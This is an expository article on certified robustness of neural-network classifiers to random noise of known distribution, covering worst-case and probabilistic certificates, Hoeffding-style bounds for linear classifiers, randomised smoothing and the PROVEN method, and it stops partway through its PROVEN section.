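# Certified robustness to noise with a known distribution

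## What a certificate promises when the noise distribution is known

Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that aims to prove that a trained model keeps its output when its input changes. Most of the research deals with neural networks that classify images, and it grew out of a security problem. For many trained networks, a change too small to see on a display can flip the predicted class. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the field, that tests measure robustness only against the disturbances they include. A certificate is computed from the trained model and covers every disturbance in a stated set.

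The usual certificate treats the disturbance as if an opponent had chosen it. But much of the noise that affects a deployed classifier is not chosen by anyone, such as when a camera rounds brightness to 256 levels, software resizes a picture, or a microphone picks up a fan. Engineers often know a good deal about the statistics of such noise. When they do, they can ask for a different guarantee, that the noise changes the prediction with at most a small, stated probability.

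### Margins and norm balls

A classifier takes an input x, for instance an image written as a list of pixel values, and computes a score f_i(x) for each of K classes. It predicts the class with the highest score. Fix an input x₀ and let c be its predicted class. The margin against a rival class t is

g_t(x) = f_c(x) − f_t(x).

If a digit reader gives "7" a score of 9.1 and "1" a score of 6.4, the margin of "7" over "1" is 2.7. The prediction cannot change to class t while the margin over class t is positive, and it cannot change at all while all K − 1 margins are positive.

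A norm ball of radius ε around x₀ contains every input within distance ε of x₀. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, and under the ℓ2 norm it is Euclidean length. In an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255, every pixel value of an 8-bit image can therefore change independently by up to two brightness levels.

A worst-case certificate is a proof that no point of the ball changes the prediction. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, formulate this as minimising the margin over the ball and checking the sign of the minimum. The certified radius is the largest ε for which a method completes the proof. It is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, and a cruder method gives a smaller radius for the same network. The certificate guarantees only that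 the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. As Brau and colleagues stress, a network that is confidently wrong at x₀ gives the same wrong prediction throughout the certified ball.

### Why the exact radius is hard to compute

Most networks in this literature use the ReLU, a unit that passes positive values through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For ReLU networks, deciding whether a norm ball contains an input that changes the prediction is NP-complete. No known method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and a method that did so for one NP-complete problem could be used to solve all the others in polynomial time.

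Katz and colleagues published this result in 2017. In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing an offending input and running the network to check it, but they gave no limit on how many digits the input might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active or outputs zero. Once those states are fixed, the network is a linear function, and the search for an offending input becomes a linear programme, which can be solved in polynomial time. The difficulty is therefore in finding the right pattern of active ReLUs, since a network with m ReLUs has up to 2^m patterns. If m stays below a fixed bound, the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time.

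The other half of the proof encodes a logical formula as a network, so that an offending input exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Network inputs are real numbers, and the original encoding did not always exclude values between "true" and "false". Sälzer and Lange fixed this too, then showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. It is also hard for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive).

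Researchers have responded with two kinds of verifier. A complete verifier certifies every true statement given enough time, but some instances take very long. An incomplete verifier replaces the network with something simpler that encloses it. The most common choice is linear bound propagation, which bounds the output above and below by linear functions of the input over the ball. If the enclosure is valid, the method is sound, meaning that everything it certifies is true, but it leaves some true statements unproved.

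### Worst-case certification in 2026

Verification works better in practice than the theory might suggest. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools run linear bound propagation on graphics processors and split the problem into smaller cases where the bounds are too loose. Three tools settled all 186 questions about a set of 300-neuron networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, with a limit of about two minutes per question. Early attempts at the same questions took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, also settled all 18 questions about an image network with 138 million parameters, though in some of those questions only one pixel could vary.

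Image classifiers that must withstand a change to every pixel are harder to verify. One of the competition's benchmarks used networks trained to be certifiable, each for its own radius. The table gives results for three of them, using α,β-CROWN with 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier completes a proof.

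| Image set and ℓ∞ radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided at the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

The first two rows show that training for the guarantee lowers ordinary accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network trained for the larger radius loses 26 percentage points, and the verifier still certifies barely a third of the images.

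Another line of work builds networks with a known Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the scores can change as the input changes. Dividing the margin by a multiple of that constant gives a certified radius after a single run of the network. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to networks with a billion parameters and to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Certification is less advanced for transformers. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and about 60% accuracy, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties at a radius of 1/255. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200. This result is hard to assess because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go undetected.

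Certificates can also fail because the theorems assume real numbers, while the programs use floating-point ones. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which flaws in a certifier's code led it to certify a model on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, even though attacks found adversarial examples within the certified radius.

### Where the question came from

In *PROVEN*, Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018) asked what guarantee a network can have when random noise, rather than an attack, perturbs its input. They named data quantisation, input preprocessing and environmental background noise as sources of such noise. They argued that the worst-case certificate "may be too conservative" when the distribution of the perturbation is known. Earlier studies of random noise had relied on conditions that are hard to check on a real network, such as nearly flat decision boundaries around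 each input. PROVEN instead adds a noise distribution to existing worst-case bounds.

The conference version of *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2019) also reported that simple random perturbations can cause misclassification rates of up to 100% on networks for small images. This is consistent with the remark of Brau and colleagues that one rarely meets an adversarial perturbation by chance, because they make an exception for large perturbations. An attacker can succeed with a perturbation just beyond the true worst-case radius, but random noise usually has to be a good deal larger to do any harm. Between those two sizes, a worst-case certificate is impossible even though the noise is nearly harmless.

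### The probabilistic certificate

Let X be the noisy input, drawn from a distribution D centred on x₀. A probabilistic certificate against the rival t is a proof that

P[g_t(X) > 0] ≥ 1 − η,

where the failure probability η is the permitted chance, over draws of the noise, that the prediction gives way. To cover all rivals together it is enough to add up their failure probabilities. With ten classes and a total η of 0.01, for example, one can show that each of the nine margins fails with probability at most 0.01/9.

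Knowing the noise distribution can allow a certificate to cover larger noise. Suppose the input is a single number, and the prediction survives every downward change and every upward change smaller than 0.9. No worst-case certificate can extend beyond 0.9, because an adversary allowed changes of up to 1 could choose 0.95 and succeed every time. But if the noise is uniform between −1 and 1, it changes the prediction only when it falls between 0.9 and 1. This happens with probability 0.05, so a probabilistic certificate with η = 0.05 holds for noise of size 1.

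A worst-case certificate always implies a probabilistic one. If the noise lands inside the certified ball with probability at least 1 − η, the prediction stays the same with at least that probability. This bound is often loose because it counts every draw outside the ball as a failure.

Both guarantees concern a single clean input x₀, but a deployed classifier receives only a noisy version of it. A worst-case certificate computed at the received image is still useful, because if every point within ε of that image gets the same prediction, and the noise was no larger than ε, then the clean image gets that prediction too. A probabilistic certificate computed there gives no such assurance about the one draw of noise that has already occurred. It is more useful to engineers before deployment, for measuring on clean test images how often noise will change the prediction.

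### What it means to know the distribution

In the strongest case, the engineer knows the full distribution. Weng and colleagues treat two versions of this case: independent coordinates, each with a known density, and Gaussian noise with a known covariance matrix. The matrix records how strongly each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together.

More often, someone knows or assumes the family of the noise distribution and fits its parameters to measurements. An engineer might record a few hundred frames with the lens cap on and estimate a Gaussian from them. The certificate then holds for the fitted Gaussian, and whether it holds for the camera depends on how well that Gaussian matches the camera's noise.

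The weakest assumptions that Weng and colleagues handle are that the coordinates are independent, symmetric about their mean and confined to a known range, with no density specified. In the one-number example, noise that jumps between −1 and +1 with equal chance is symmetric and stays within the range, yet the prediction fails half the time. Symmetry and bounds alone therefore guarantee nothing better than η = 0.5. Independence begins to help when the input has many coordinates whose errors can offset one another.

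The same choice exists in optimisation generally. Anderson and colleagues contrast robust optimisation, which allows for any outcome within a set, with stochastic optimisation, which assumes a wholly or partly known distribution and tends to be less conservative. Distributionally robust optimisation lies between the two and guards against every distribution close to the measured one.

### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

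Reports of certified robustness contain percentages of three kinds. Suppose that a camera reads the digits on a gas meter.

| What varies | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The noise on one input | η, failure probability | For this photograph, at most 1 draw of sensor noise in 1,000 changes the digit. |
| The samples used to compute the certificate | δ, sampling error | An engineer tests 10,000 simulated noisy copies, and the chance that an unlucky batch produces a false certificate is at most 1 in 100. |
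| The inputs that the system meets | none; reported as certified accuracy | The classifier reads 92% of the photographs correctly and with a certificate. |

More simulation can make δ arbitrarily small, but it doesn't make the network less sensitive to noise. Even a small η adds up over time. If each of a million photographs has a certificate with η = 0.0001, noise may still change up to 100 readings on average. Certified accuracy is measured on a finite test set, so it applies in the field only to the extent that the test photographs resemble the ones taken there.

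The word "confidence" adds to the confusion. Weng and colleagues use "99.99% confidence" for a probability over the noise, so η = 0.0001, whereas statisticians normally use "confidence" for 1 − δ. Both quantities appear in *BaB-prob* (2025), which presents a verifier for networks under Gaussian noise. Its experiments test whether the margin holds with probability at least 0.95, so η = 0.05, and its answers also have a δ because the verifier estimates probabilities by sampling. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids sampling error. It uses samples only to decide how to divide up the input space, and then computes a guaranteed range for the probability that the output is safe.

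### Noise that someone adds on purpose

Randomised smoothing also combines a classifier with a known noise distribution. The operator deliberately adds noise, usually Gaussian, to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. Weng and colleagues distinguish their problem from smoothing because smoothing changes the prediction rule. They study a standard network, which receives one noisy input and classifies it once.

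Smoothing gives the voting classifier a worst-case certificate against any perturbation within a certain ℓ2 radius, which grows with the lead of the winning class. Since the operator can only estimate the vote from samples, the certificate has a sampling error δ, and a smaller δ requires more runs of the network. There is no η, because no perturbation within the radius may change the winning class.

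Suppose a network correctly classifies 70% of the noisy copies of an image as "7". Used as an ordinary classifier on images with that noise, it fails with probability 0.3, which is a poor result. A smoothed classifier takes a vote over the noisy copies, and a 70% majority is enough to certify its prediction against an attacker. The certificate applies only to the vote, so an operator who runs the network once per image gets no protection from it.

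## A linear classifier: why random noise is easier to withstand than chosen noise

A linear classifier computes its score as a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. Few image tasks are simple enough for one, but its worst-case certificate has an exact formula and its probabilistic certificate needs only a short proof. Comparing the two shows why random noise can be easier to withstand than chosen noise, and when it isn't. The calculation also carries over to deep networks, because linear bound propagation bounds their margins above and below by linear functions.

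With two classes, the margin is g(x) = w·x + b, where w contains one weight for each of the d coordinates and b is a constant. With more classes, the calculation runs once for each rival, and w is the difference between the weights of the predicted class and those of the rival. Let m be the margin at the clean input x₀. Noise n changes it to m + w·n, so the prediction fails when

w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + w_d n_d ≤ −m.

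### The worst case

Suppose that no coordinate changes by more than ε. An attacker does the most damage by moving every coordinate by the full ε, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. The margin then falls by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), or ε‖w‖₁ for short. A worst-case certificate therefore exists exactly when

ε‖w‖₁ < m.

If a picture of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and every weight equals 1, the worst-case limit is ε = m/784.

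### Independent errors cancel

Random noise almost never moves every pixel in the harmful direction. If the errors are independent and symmetric about zero, the chance that all 784 have the harmful sign is at most 1 in 2⁷⁸⁴. Usually about half the errors raise the margin and half lower it, so most of their effect cancels. Hoeffding's inequality (1963) quantifies this cancellation. Its proof has four steps when the errors are independent, symmetric and no larger than ε.

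1. Pick any s > 0. The prediction fails exactly when e^(−s w·n) ≥ e^(sm). By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity with mean A reaches the level B with probability at most A/B. The failure probability is therefore at most e^(−sm) E[e^(−s w·n)].
2. Because the errors are independent, the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations E[e^(−s wᵢnᵢ)].
3. Because each error is symmetric, one can average the terms for nᵢ and −nᵢ, which turns each factor into E[cosh(s wᵢnᵢ)]. This is at most cosh(s wᵢε), and comparing power series term by term gives cosh(z) ≤ e^(z²/2). The product of all the factors is then at most e^(s²ε²‖w‖₂²/2), where ‖w‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights.
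4. The choice s = m/(ε²‖w‖₂²) makes the bound as small as possible.

The result is

P[failure] ≤ exp(−m² / (2ε²‖w‖₂²)).

A slightly longer argument gives the same bound for errors that have mean zero without being symmetric. Setting the right-hand side equal to η and solving for ε gives the largest noise that the bound can certify:

ε = m / (‖w‖₂ √(2 ln(1/η))).

For the digit classifier, ‖w‖₂ = √784 = 28. With η = 0.0001, the square root is 4.29, so ε = m/120, about 6.5 times the worst-case limit. Reducing the failure probability η to 10⁻⁸ lowers the limit only to m/170.

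### What a known density adds

Hoeffding's bound has to hold for all independent errors with symmetric distributions on the interval from −ε to ε. The most harmful errors are always +ε or −ε, since these have the largest variance. An engineer who knows that the errors are uniform on the interval can use their smaller variance of ε²/3 each, which gives w·n a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂/√3.

A sum of many independent terms usually has a nearly Gaussian distribution. A Gaussian variable falls more than 3.72 standard deviations below its mean with probability 0.0001. If m must be at least 3.72 standard deviations, ε can be as large as m/60, which is 13 times the worst-case limit.

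This last figure is an unproved estimate, because the central limit theorem describes the limit as the number of terms grows, and this sum has only 784. The Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the error for a finite number of terms, but here only to about 0.02, 200 times the failure probability in question. The estimate is very good for 784 equal weights and uniform noise, but it can be unsafe for other noise. For example, if each pixel has a one in a thousand chance of jumping by +ε or −ε and otherwise stays the same, the Gaussian approximation gives a failure probability of η = 0.0001 at a margin of about 3.3ε, but the true probability there is about 0.0005.

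For uniform noise, a tighter bound in the third step of the proof recovers most of the gain. The exact expectation for a uniform error is sinh(z)/z, with z = s wᵢε. This is at most e^(z²/6), which can replace the bound e^(z²/2) and raises the certified limit by a factor of √3, to m/69.

| What the engineer knows about the errors | Largest ε for η = 0.0001 | Compared with worst case | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
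| None exceeds ε | m/784 | 1 | Yes |
| Also independent and symmetric | m/120 | 6.5 times | Yes |
| Also uniform, exponential bound | m/69 | 11 times | Yes |
| Also uniform, Gaussian approximation | m/60 | 13 times | No |

The largest improvement in the table comes from the noise being independent across pixels. Nearly all of that improvement would disappear if the noise brightened or darkened all the pixels together, so correlated sensor noise is much harder to withstand.

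### When there is no gain

Dividing the Hoeffding limit by the worst-case limit gives a general formula for the gain:

gain = (‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂) / √(2 ln(1/η)).

The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ measures how evenly the classifier spreads its weight over the coordinates. It is √d when all the weights have the same size, and 1 when only one of them is nonzero.

If only one weight is nonzero, the noise in different coordinates cannot cancel out. The worst-case limit is then m/|w₁|, and for η = 0.0001 Hoeffding's inequality certifies less than a quarter of that radius. Just below the worst-case limit, failure is impossible, but the inequality guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 0.61. Both bounds are valid, so a verifier can compute both and report the larger radius. If the classifier has k equal nonzero weights, Hoeffding's inequality certifies the larger radius for the same η once k reaches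 19.

Weights that point in a random direction are nearly as good as equal ones. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, proved that the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ then approaches √(2d/π), or about 0.8√d, as the dimension grows. For 784 pixels this gives a gain of about 5 at η = 0.0001. They also proved that, for uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball, the noise that a linear classifier tolerates at a small fixed η equals the worst-case radius multiplied by ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ and by a factor that depends only on η and is bounded above and below. A better proof can therefore improve the constant, as the uniform calculation did, but it cannot make a classifier that relies on one pixel benefit from the other 783.

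They checked this on a linear classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with 84% accuracy. For 1,000 test images, they searched for the noise size at which 1.5% of random draws changed the prediction. After they fitted one constant, the formula closely predicted this size for noise from several kinds of norm ball.

### Measuring noise by its length

The comparison changes if we measure a perturbation by its Euclidean length instead of its largest coordinate. The shortest perturbation that changes a linear classifier's prediction goes straight towards the decision boundary, the surface where the margin is zero, and has length r = m/‖w‖₂. Random noise moves the input mostly parallel to the boundary, because in d dimensions its component in any fixed direction is typically only 1/√d of its length. The noise must therefore be about √d times longer than the shortest adversarial perturbation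 to reach the boundary.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, turned this picture into a theorem for linear classifiers with two classes. They draw noise uniformly from the surface of a sphere and look for the largest sphere on which the prediction fails with probability at most η. They then average its radius over the data and compare it with the average length of the shortest adversarial perturbation. For η below 1/12,

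√d / √(2 ln(2/η)) ≤ average noise length / average adversarial length ≤ √d / √(1 − 12η).

The weights do not appear in this formula, so even a classifier with a single nonzero weight withstands random noise larger than adversarial noise by a factor of order √d. This is consistent with the ℓ∞ result. An attacker with a fixed Euclidean length can put the whole perturbation on the one pixel that matters, while random noise of the same length falls almost entirely on pixels that the classifier ignores. In an ℓ∞ ball, both the attacker and the noise can change that pixel by up to ε, so the attacker has no such advantage. A claim that a classifier withstands much more random noise than adversarial noise therefore means little unless it specifies how both were measured.

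The experiments agree with the theorem. Fawzi and colleagues trained linear support vector machines on two tasks, scaled every image to length 1, and tested 500 random draws of noise per image with η = 0.01.

| Task | Average adversarial length | Average noise length | Ratio | Gaussian prediction, √d/2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 4 or 5 (d = 784) | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 | 12 |
| Airplane or automobile (d = 3,072) | 0.04 | 0.94 | 24 | 24 |

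The adversarial lengths have only one significant digit, so the exact match is partly luck. Noise of length 0.97 is nearly as long as the digit image, and longer than the average distance of 0.72 from a digit to the nearest example of the other class. Classifiers with quadratic and cubic boundaries gave ratios between 10 and 25 on the two tasks, although the theorem does not cover them.

### An attacker with partial control

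*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies a mixture of the two kinds of noise. An m′-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space is chosen at random, and an attacker then picks the shortest perturbation within it that changes the prediction. The attacker can move the input in any direction when m′ = d, but can only choose how far to move it along a random line when m′ = 1.

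For linear classifiers with any number of classes, they proved that the shortest such perturbation is about √(d/m′) times as long as the shortest unrestricted one. The result holds with high probability over the choice of subspace and is quite precise when m′ is in the hundreds, but it is loose for a single random line. With one rival class and a probability of at least 0.9, it guarantees only that the length is between 0.31√d and 33√d times the unrestricted length. Some looseness is unavoidable because a random line may run almost parallel to the boundary.

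Because of the square root, an attacker who controls a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as an attacker who controls all of them. A perturbation of that length may still be invisible on a large photograph. One demonstration restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. This subspace had 228 times fewer dimensions than the image, but it still contained an invisible perturbation that changed the prediction.

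### Curved boundaries

A neural network's decision boundary is not a plane, so the theorem needs an assumption about how much it bends. Fawzi and colleagues assume that the boundary between each pair of classes is smooth. At every point of the boundary they fit the largest ball that touches it there and stays on one side, and they do this for both sides. The curvature κ is one divided by the radius of the smallest ball. The factor √(d/m′) carries over, with somewhat wider constants, if

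κr ≤ 0.2 m′ / (ζd),

where r is the distance from x₀ to the boundary, and ζ depends on m′ and on the probability with which the result should hold. The assumption applies only to rivals whose boundaries are reasonably close to x₀.

For large m′, ζ is close to 1. For a single random line and a probability of 0.8, ζ is about 1,090. With 3,072 coordinates, even the smallest ball must then have a radius about 17 million times r, which is an extreme requirement for a theorem about purely random noise. ReLU networks fail it wherever their boundaries have kinks, because no ball fits into the inside of a sharp corner.

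The paper does not estimate κ, which is hard to do in high dimensions. Instead, it plots two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three networks. In these slices, the boundaries bend little except where those of two different classes meet. The curvature in one set of slices was small enough to satisfy the condition with m′ = d/1,000, although a slice can miss the sharpest bends.

Their measurements on real networks are stronger evidence than the theorem. They tested four image classifiers, from a small network for digits to VGG-19, a 19-layer network for photographs, on 1,000 images each. For subspaces with between a quarter and a hundredth of the full dimension, the average perturbation length was within 10% of the prediction. The perturbations came from a heuristic search, so shorter ones may exist in both the subspace and the full space. For the larger images, the smallest subspaces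 tested also had m′ well above 1.

Franceschi and colleagues weakened the assumption and tested purely random noise. They require the boundary to lie between two parallel planes near the boundary point closest to x₀, in a region large enough to hold the noise. They allow kinks and a small proportion of exceptions. On 200 photographs, the linear formula, with the constant they had fitted to the linear digit classifier, closely predicted the amount of uniform noise needed to change VGG-19's prediction in 1.5% of draws.

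These results explain why trained networks tolerate so much random noise, but they are not certificates. Certifying an image with either theorem would require the distance to the nearest error, which is the quantity that is hard to compute in worst-case verification, and a proof that the boundary near that image is flat enough.

### From a failure rate to the nearest error

Sampling makes it easy to estimate how often random noise changes a prediction, so we can also run the argument backwards and ask what that rate implies about an attacker.

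For a linear classifier and Gaussian noise, the rate determines the answer exactly. Let each coordinate have an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. Then w·n is Gaussian with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, and the failure probability is

η = Φ(−m / (σ‖w‖₂)) = Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and r is again the distance to the boundary. Solving for r gives

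r = σΦ⁻¹(1 − η).

If σ = 0.1 and the failure rate is exactly 0.0001, then r = 0.1 × 3.72 = 0.37. The typical length of the noise is σ√d, which is 5.5 for a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, since it has 3,072 coordinates. The classifier is therefore right on 9,999 of every 10,000 noisy images at a distance of about 5.5, even though there is an error only 0.37 away, 15 times closer. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker can reach that error by changing each coordinate by an average of less than two brightness levels out of 255.

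*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer et al., 2019) uses this formula to argue that adversarial examples should not be surprising. In the paper's example, a failure rate of 1% puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. Cutting the rate to 0.01% increases that distance to only 0.37. Even with very strong noise of σ = 0.6, the failure rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be 5 away.

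To test whether networks behave the same way, they found the σ at which noise caused a 1% error rate on each test image, then searched for the nearest error with a gradient-based attack. They did this for ordinary networks, networks trained on noisy images and a network trained against attacks. Most results were close to the linear prediction. The network trained against attacks deviated most, and its errors were further away than the formula predicts.

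Individual images can deviate much more. For a photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 led an ImageNet classifier to predict "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack targeting that class found one at 0.189. But an attack free to target any class found a different error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance, which the rate of "miniature poodle" predictions did not indicate.

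### Errors near the noisy copies

There is a theorem that needs no assumption about the boundary, but it concerns different points. Let E be the set of all inputs on which the classifier departs from its prediction c, and suppose that the noisy input X lands in E with probability η < 1/2. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality compares E with other sets that have the same probability. If one enlarges each set by adding all points within distance t, the probability grows least for a half-space, the region on one side of a plane. Therefore

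P[X is within t of E] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(η) + t/σ).

The right-hand side reaches 1/2 when t = σΦ⁻¹(1 − η). Ford and colleagues point out that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most this value. With σ = 0.1 and η = 0.0001, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.37 of an error, for any classifier. Among classifiers with that failure rate, those with flat boundaries have the greatest median distance.

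The number is the same as in the linear case, but here it is an upper limit on robustness and applies to noisy copies about 5.5 away from the clean image. Two constructions show that this limit barely constrains the distance from the clean image.

In the first case, the classifier is right everywhere inside a ball around x₀ and wrong everywhere outside it. For noise to leave the ball with probability 0.0001, the radius must be about 5.8. The clean image is then 5.8 from the nearest error, while a typical noisy copy is only about 0.3 from one. In the second case, the classifier is also wrong in a tiny pocket at distance 0.01 from x₀. In 3,072 dimensions, a random draw has practically no chance of landing in that pocket, so the failure rate does not change measurably, but an attacker can still find it. A classifier with a failure rate of 0.0001 can therefore have its nearest error at any distance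 up to 5.8.

The inequality also assumes a failure rate of at least η, but a probabilistic certificate proves that the rate is at most η. A certificate alone therefore does not imply that errors exist near the noisy copies. That conclusion requires a measurement showing that noise sometimes causes failures.

Ford and colleagues took 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, attacked every copy, and recorded the median distance to an error. In all five networks they tested, this distance was already close to the theoretical maximum. Reshaping the decision boundary could therefore increase it only slightly, so further progress against attacks on noisy images would have to come from lower error rates in noise.

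### What the same measurement guarantees for a vote

Randomised smoothing turns the same noise measurement into a worst-case certificate for the vote over noisy copies. Let f be the original classifier, and let the added noise be Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the following theorem. Suppose that f assigns noisy copies of x₀ to class c with probability at least p_A, and to every other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A ≥ p_B. Then the smoothed classifier predicts c at every point within Euclidean distance

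R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of x₀. If only p_A is available, one can set p_B = 1 − p_A, and the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

In the proof for two classes, a perturbation v shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by v. Among all classifiers that assign at least p_A of the original cloud to class c, the one that loses the most votes after the shift is also linear, with its boundary perpendicular to v. This follows from an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics. After the shift, this classifier still assigns a proportion Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖v‖₂/σ) of the copies to c, which is more than half as long as ‖v‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other classifier that meets the p_A condition keeps at least as many votes.

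With σ = 0.1 and p_A = 0.9999, the certified radius is 0.37. If f is linear, smoothing does not change its predictions, and 0.37 is the exact distance to the nearest error for both f and the smoothed classifier. If f is a neural network, the vote and f can disagree. The tiny pocket at distance 0.01 contains too few noisy copies to affect the vote, but an attacker who sends that input directly to f gets the wrong answer. The pocket could even contain x₀, so the measurement of 0.9999 does not imply any positive radius for the original network.

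A better proof can't extend the vote's radius without more information about f. Cohen and colleagues showed that for every longer perturbation, some classifier with the same class probabilities loses the vote. Earlier proofs gave smaller radii. For example, the formula in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gives a radius of 0.31 for the same measurement.

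The theorem makes no assumption about f, so it applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on noisy ImageNet photographs and estimated p_A from 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, with a sampling error of δ = 0.001. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier classified 67% of the photographs correctly, and 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute.

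## PROVEN: adding a noise distribution to worst-case bounds

PROVEN, the method of Weng and colleagues, adds one step to an existing worst-case verifier. Such verifiers already compute a weighted sum of a neural network's inputs that lies below the network's margin throughout a norm ball. The margin is not itself a weighted sum, but it is positive wherever this lower sum is positive in the ball. PROVEN bounds the chance that noise makes the lower sum negative, which is the same problem as for a linear classifier.

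### Enclosing the margin between two linear functions

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, explain linear bound propagation on a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs and two hidden layers of two ReLUs each:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−3x₁ + 4x₂)

k₁ = ReLU(4h₁ − 2h₂), k₂ = ReLU(2h₁ + h₂)

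g = −2k₁ + k₂

Let g be the margin, which equals 6 at the clean input (0, 1). The calculation below assumes each input can change by up to ε = 0.4.

1. Find the range of the value that enters each ReLU. In the first layer, 2x₁ + x₂ lies between −0.2 and 2.2, and −3x₁ + 4x₂ lies between 1.2 and 6.8.
2. Replace each ReLU with straight lines. A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign throughout the ball is already linear there and needs no approximation. If the range runs from a negative l to a positive u, the ReLU lies below the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which has slope u/(u − l). It lies above any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1.
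3. Use these lines to bound the values that enter the next layer. The range of 4h₁ − 2h₂ turns out to be −11.2 to 3.47, so its ReLU also needs two lines.
4. Work back from the output to the inputs. A lower bound on g uses the upper line for each ReLU that has a negative weight and the lower line for each that has a positive weight.

The result is a linear function of the two inputs:

gᴸ(x) = −5.62x₁ + 7.89x₂ − 5.29.

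Swapping the lines in the same steps gives an upper function gᵁ. Because these steps work back to the inputs, they account for all the hidden values depending on the same x₁ and x₂. Simple interval arithmetic does not. In a ball of radius 2, for instance, it gives an output range of −56 to 32, while the true range is −33 to 18.9.

PROVEN can use any of three verifiers that work this way. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin, which gives the upper and lower lines of a ReLU the same slope. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which gives the lower line a slope of 1 if u ≥ |l| and 0 otherwise. This adaptive choice minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU, and it raised the average certified ℓ∞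 radius by 21% on one four-layer network. CROWN also handles smooth activations such as tanh and arctan, using tangents and chords. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) extends the bounds to convolutions, pooling, batch normalisation and residual blocks.

For a worst-case certificate, the verifier subtracts ε‖a‖₁ from the value of gᴸ at the clean input, where a is the weight vector of gᴸ. In the example this gives 2.60 − 5.40 = −2.81, so there is no certificate. A better verifier couldn't find one either, because the true margin reaches zero at a perturbation of 0.34.

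### From the lower function to a failure probability

PROVEN's main theorem follows from the enclosure. If the noisy input X always stays inside the ball, then

P[gᴸ(X) > 0] ≤ P[g(X) > 0] ≤ P[gᵁ(X) > 0].

The left-hand inequality gives the certificate, with η = P[gᴸ(X) ≤ 0]. The right-hand inequality can prove that noise changes the prediction at least a certain share of the time. If this share exceeds the permitted η, no certificate is possible.

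Let gᴸ(x) = a·x + b, and let μ = a·x₀ + b be its value at the clean input x₀. Noise n makes the lower function fail when a·n ≤ −μ. Weng and colleagues give three ways to bound the probability of this failure.

**Convolution.** If the coordinates are independent and have known densities, the density of their weighted sum is the convolution of the densities of the weighted terms. For uniform noise in the small network, this gives a failure probability of exactly 13.9% for gᴸ. The network itself fails in 1.2% of draws, so nearly all of the 13.9% comes from the looseness of the linear bound. Weng and colleagues suggest convolution when the number of inputs is not large.

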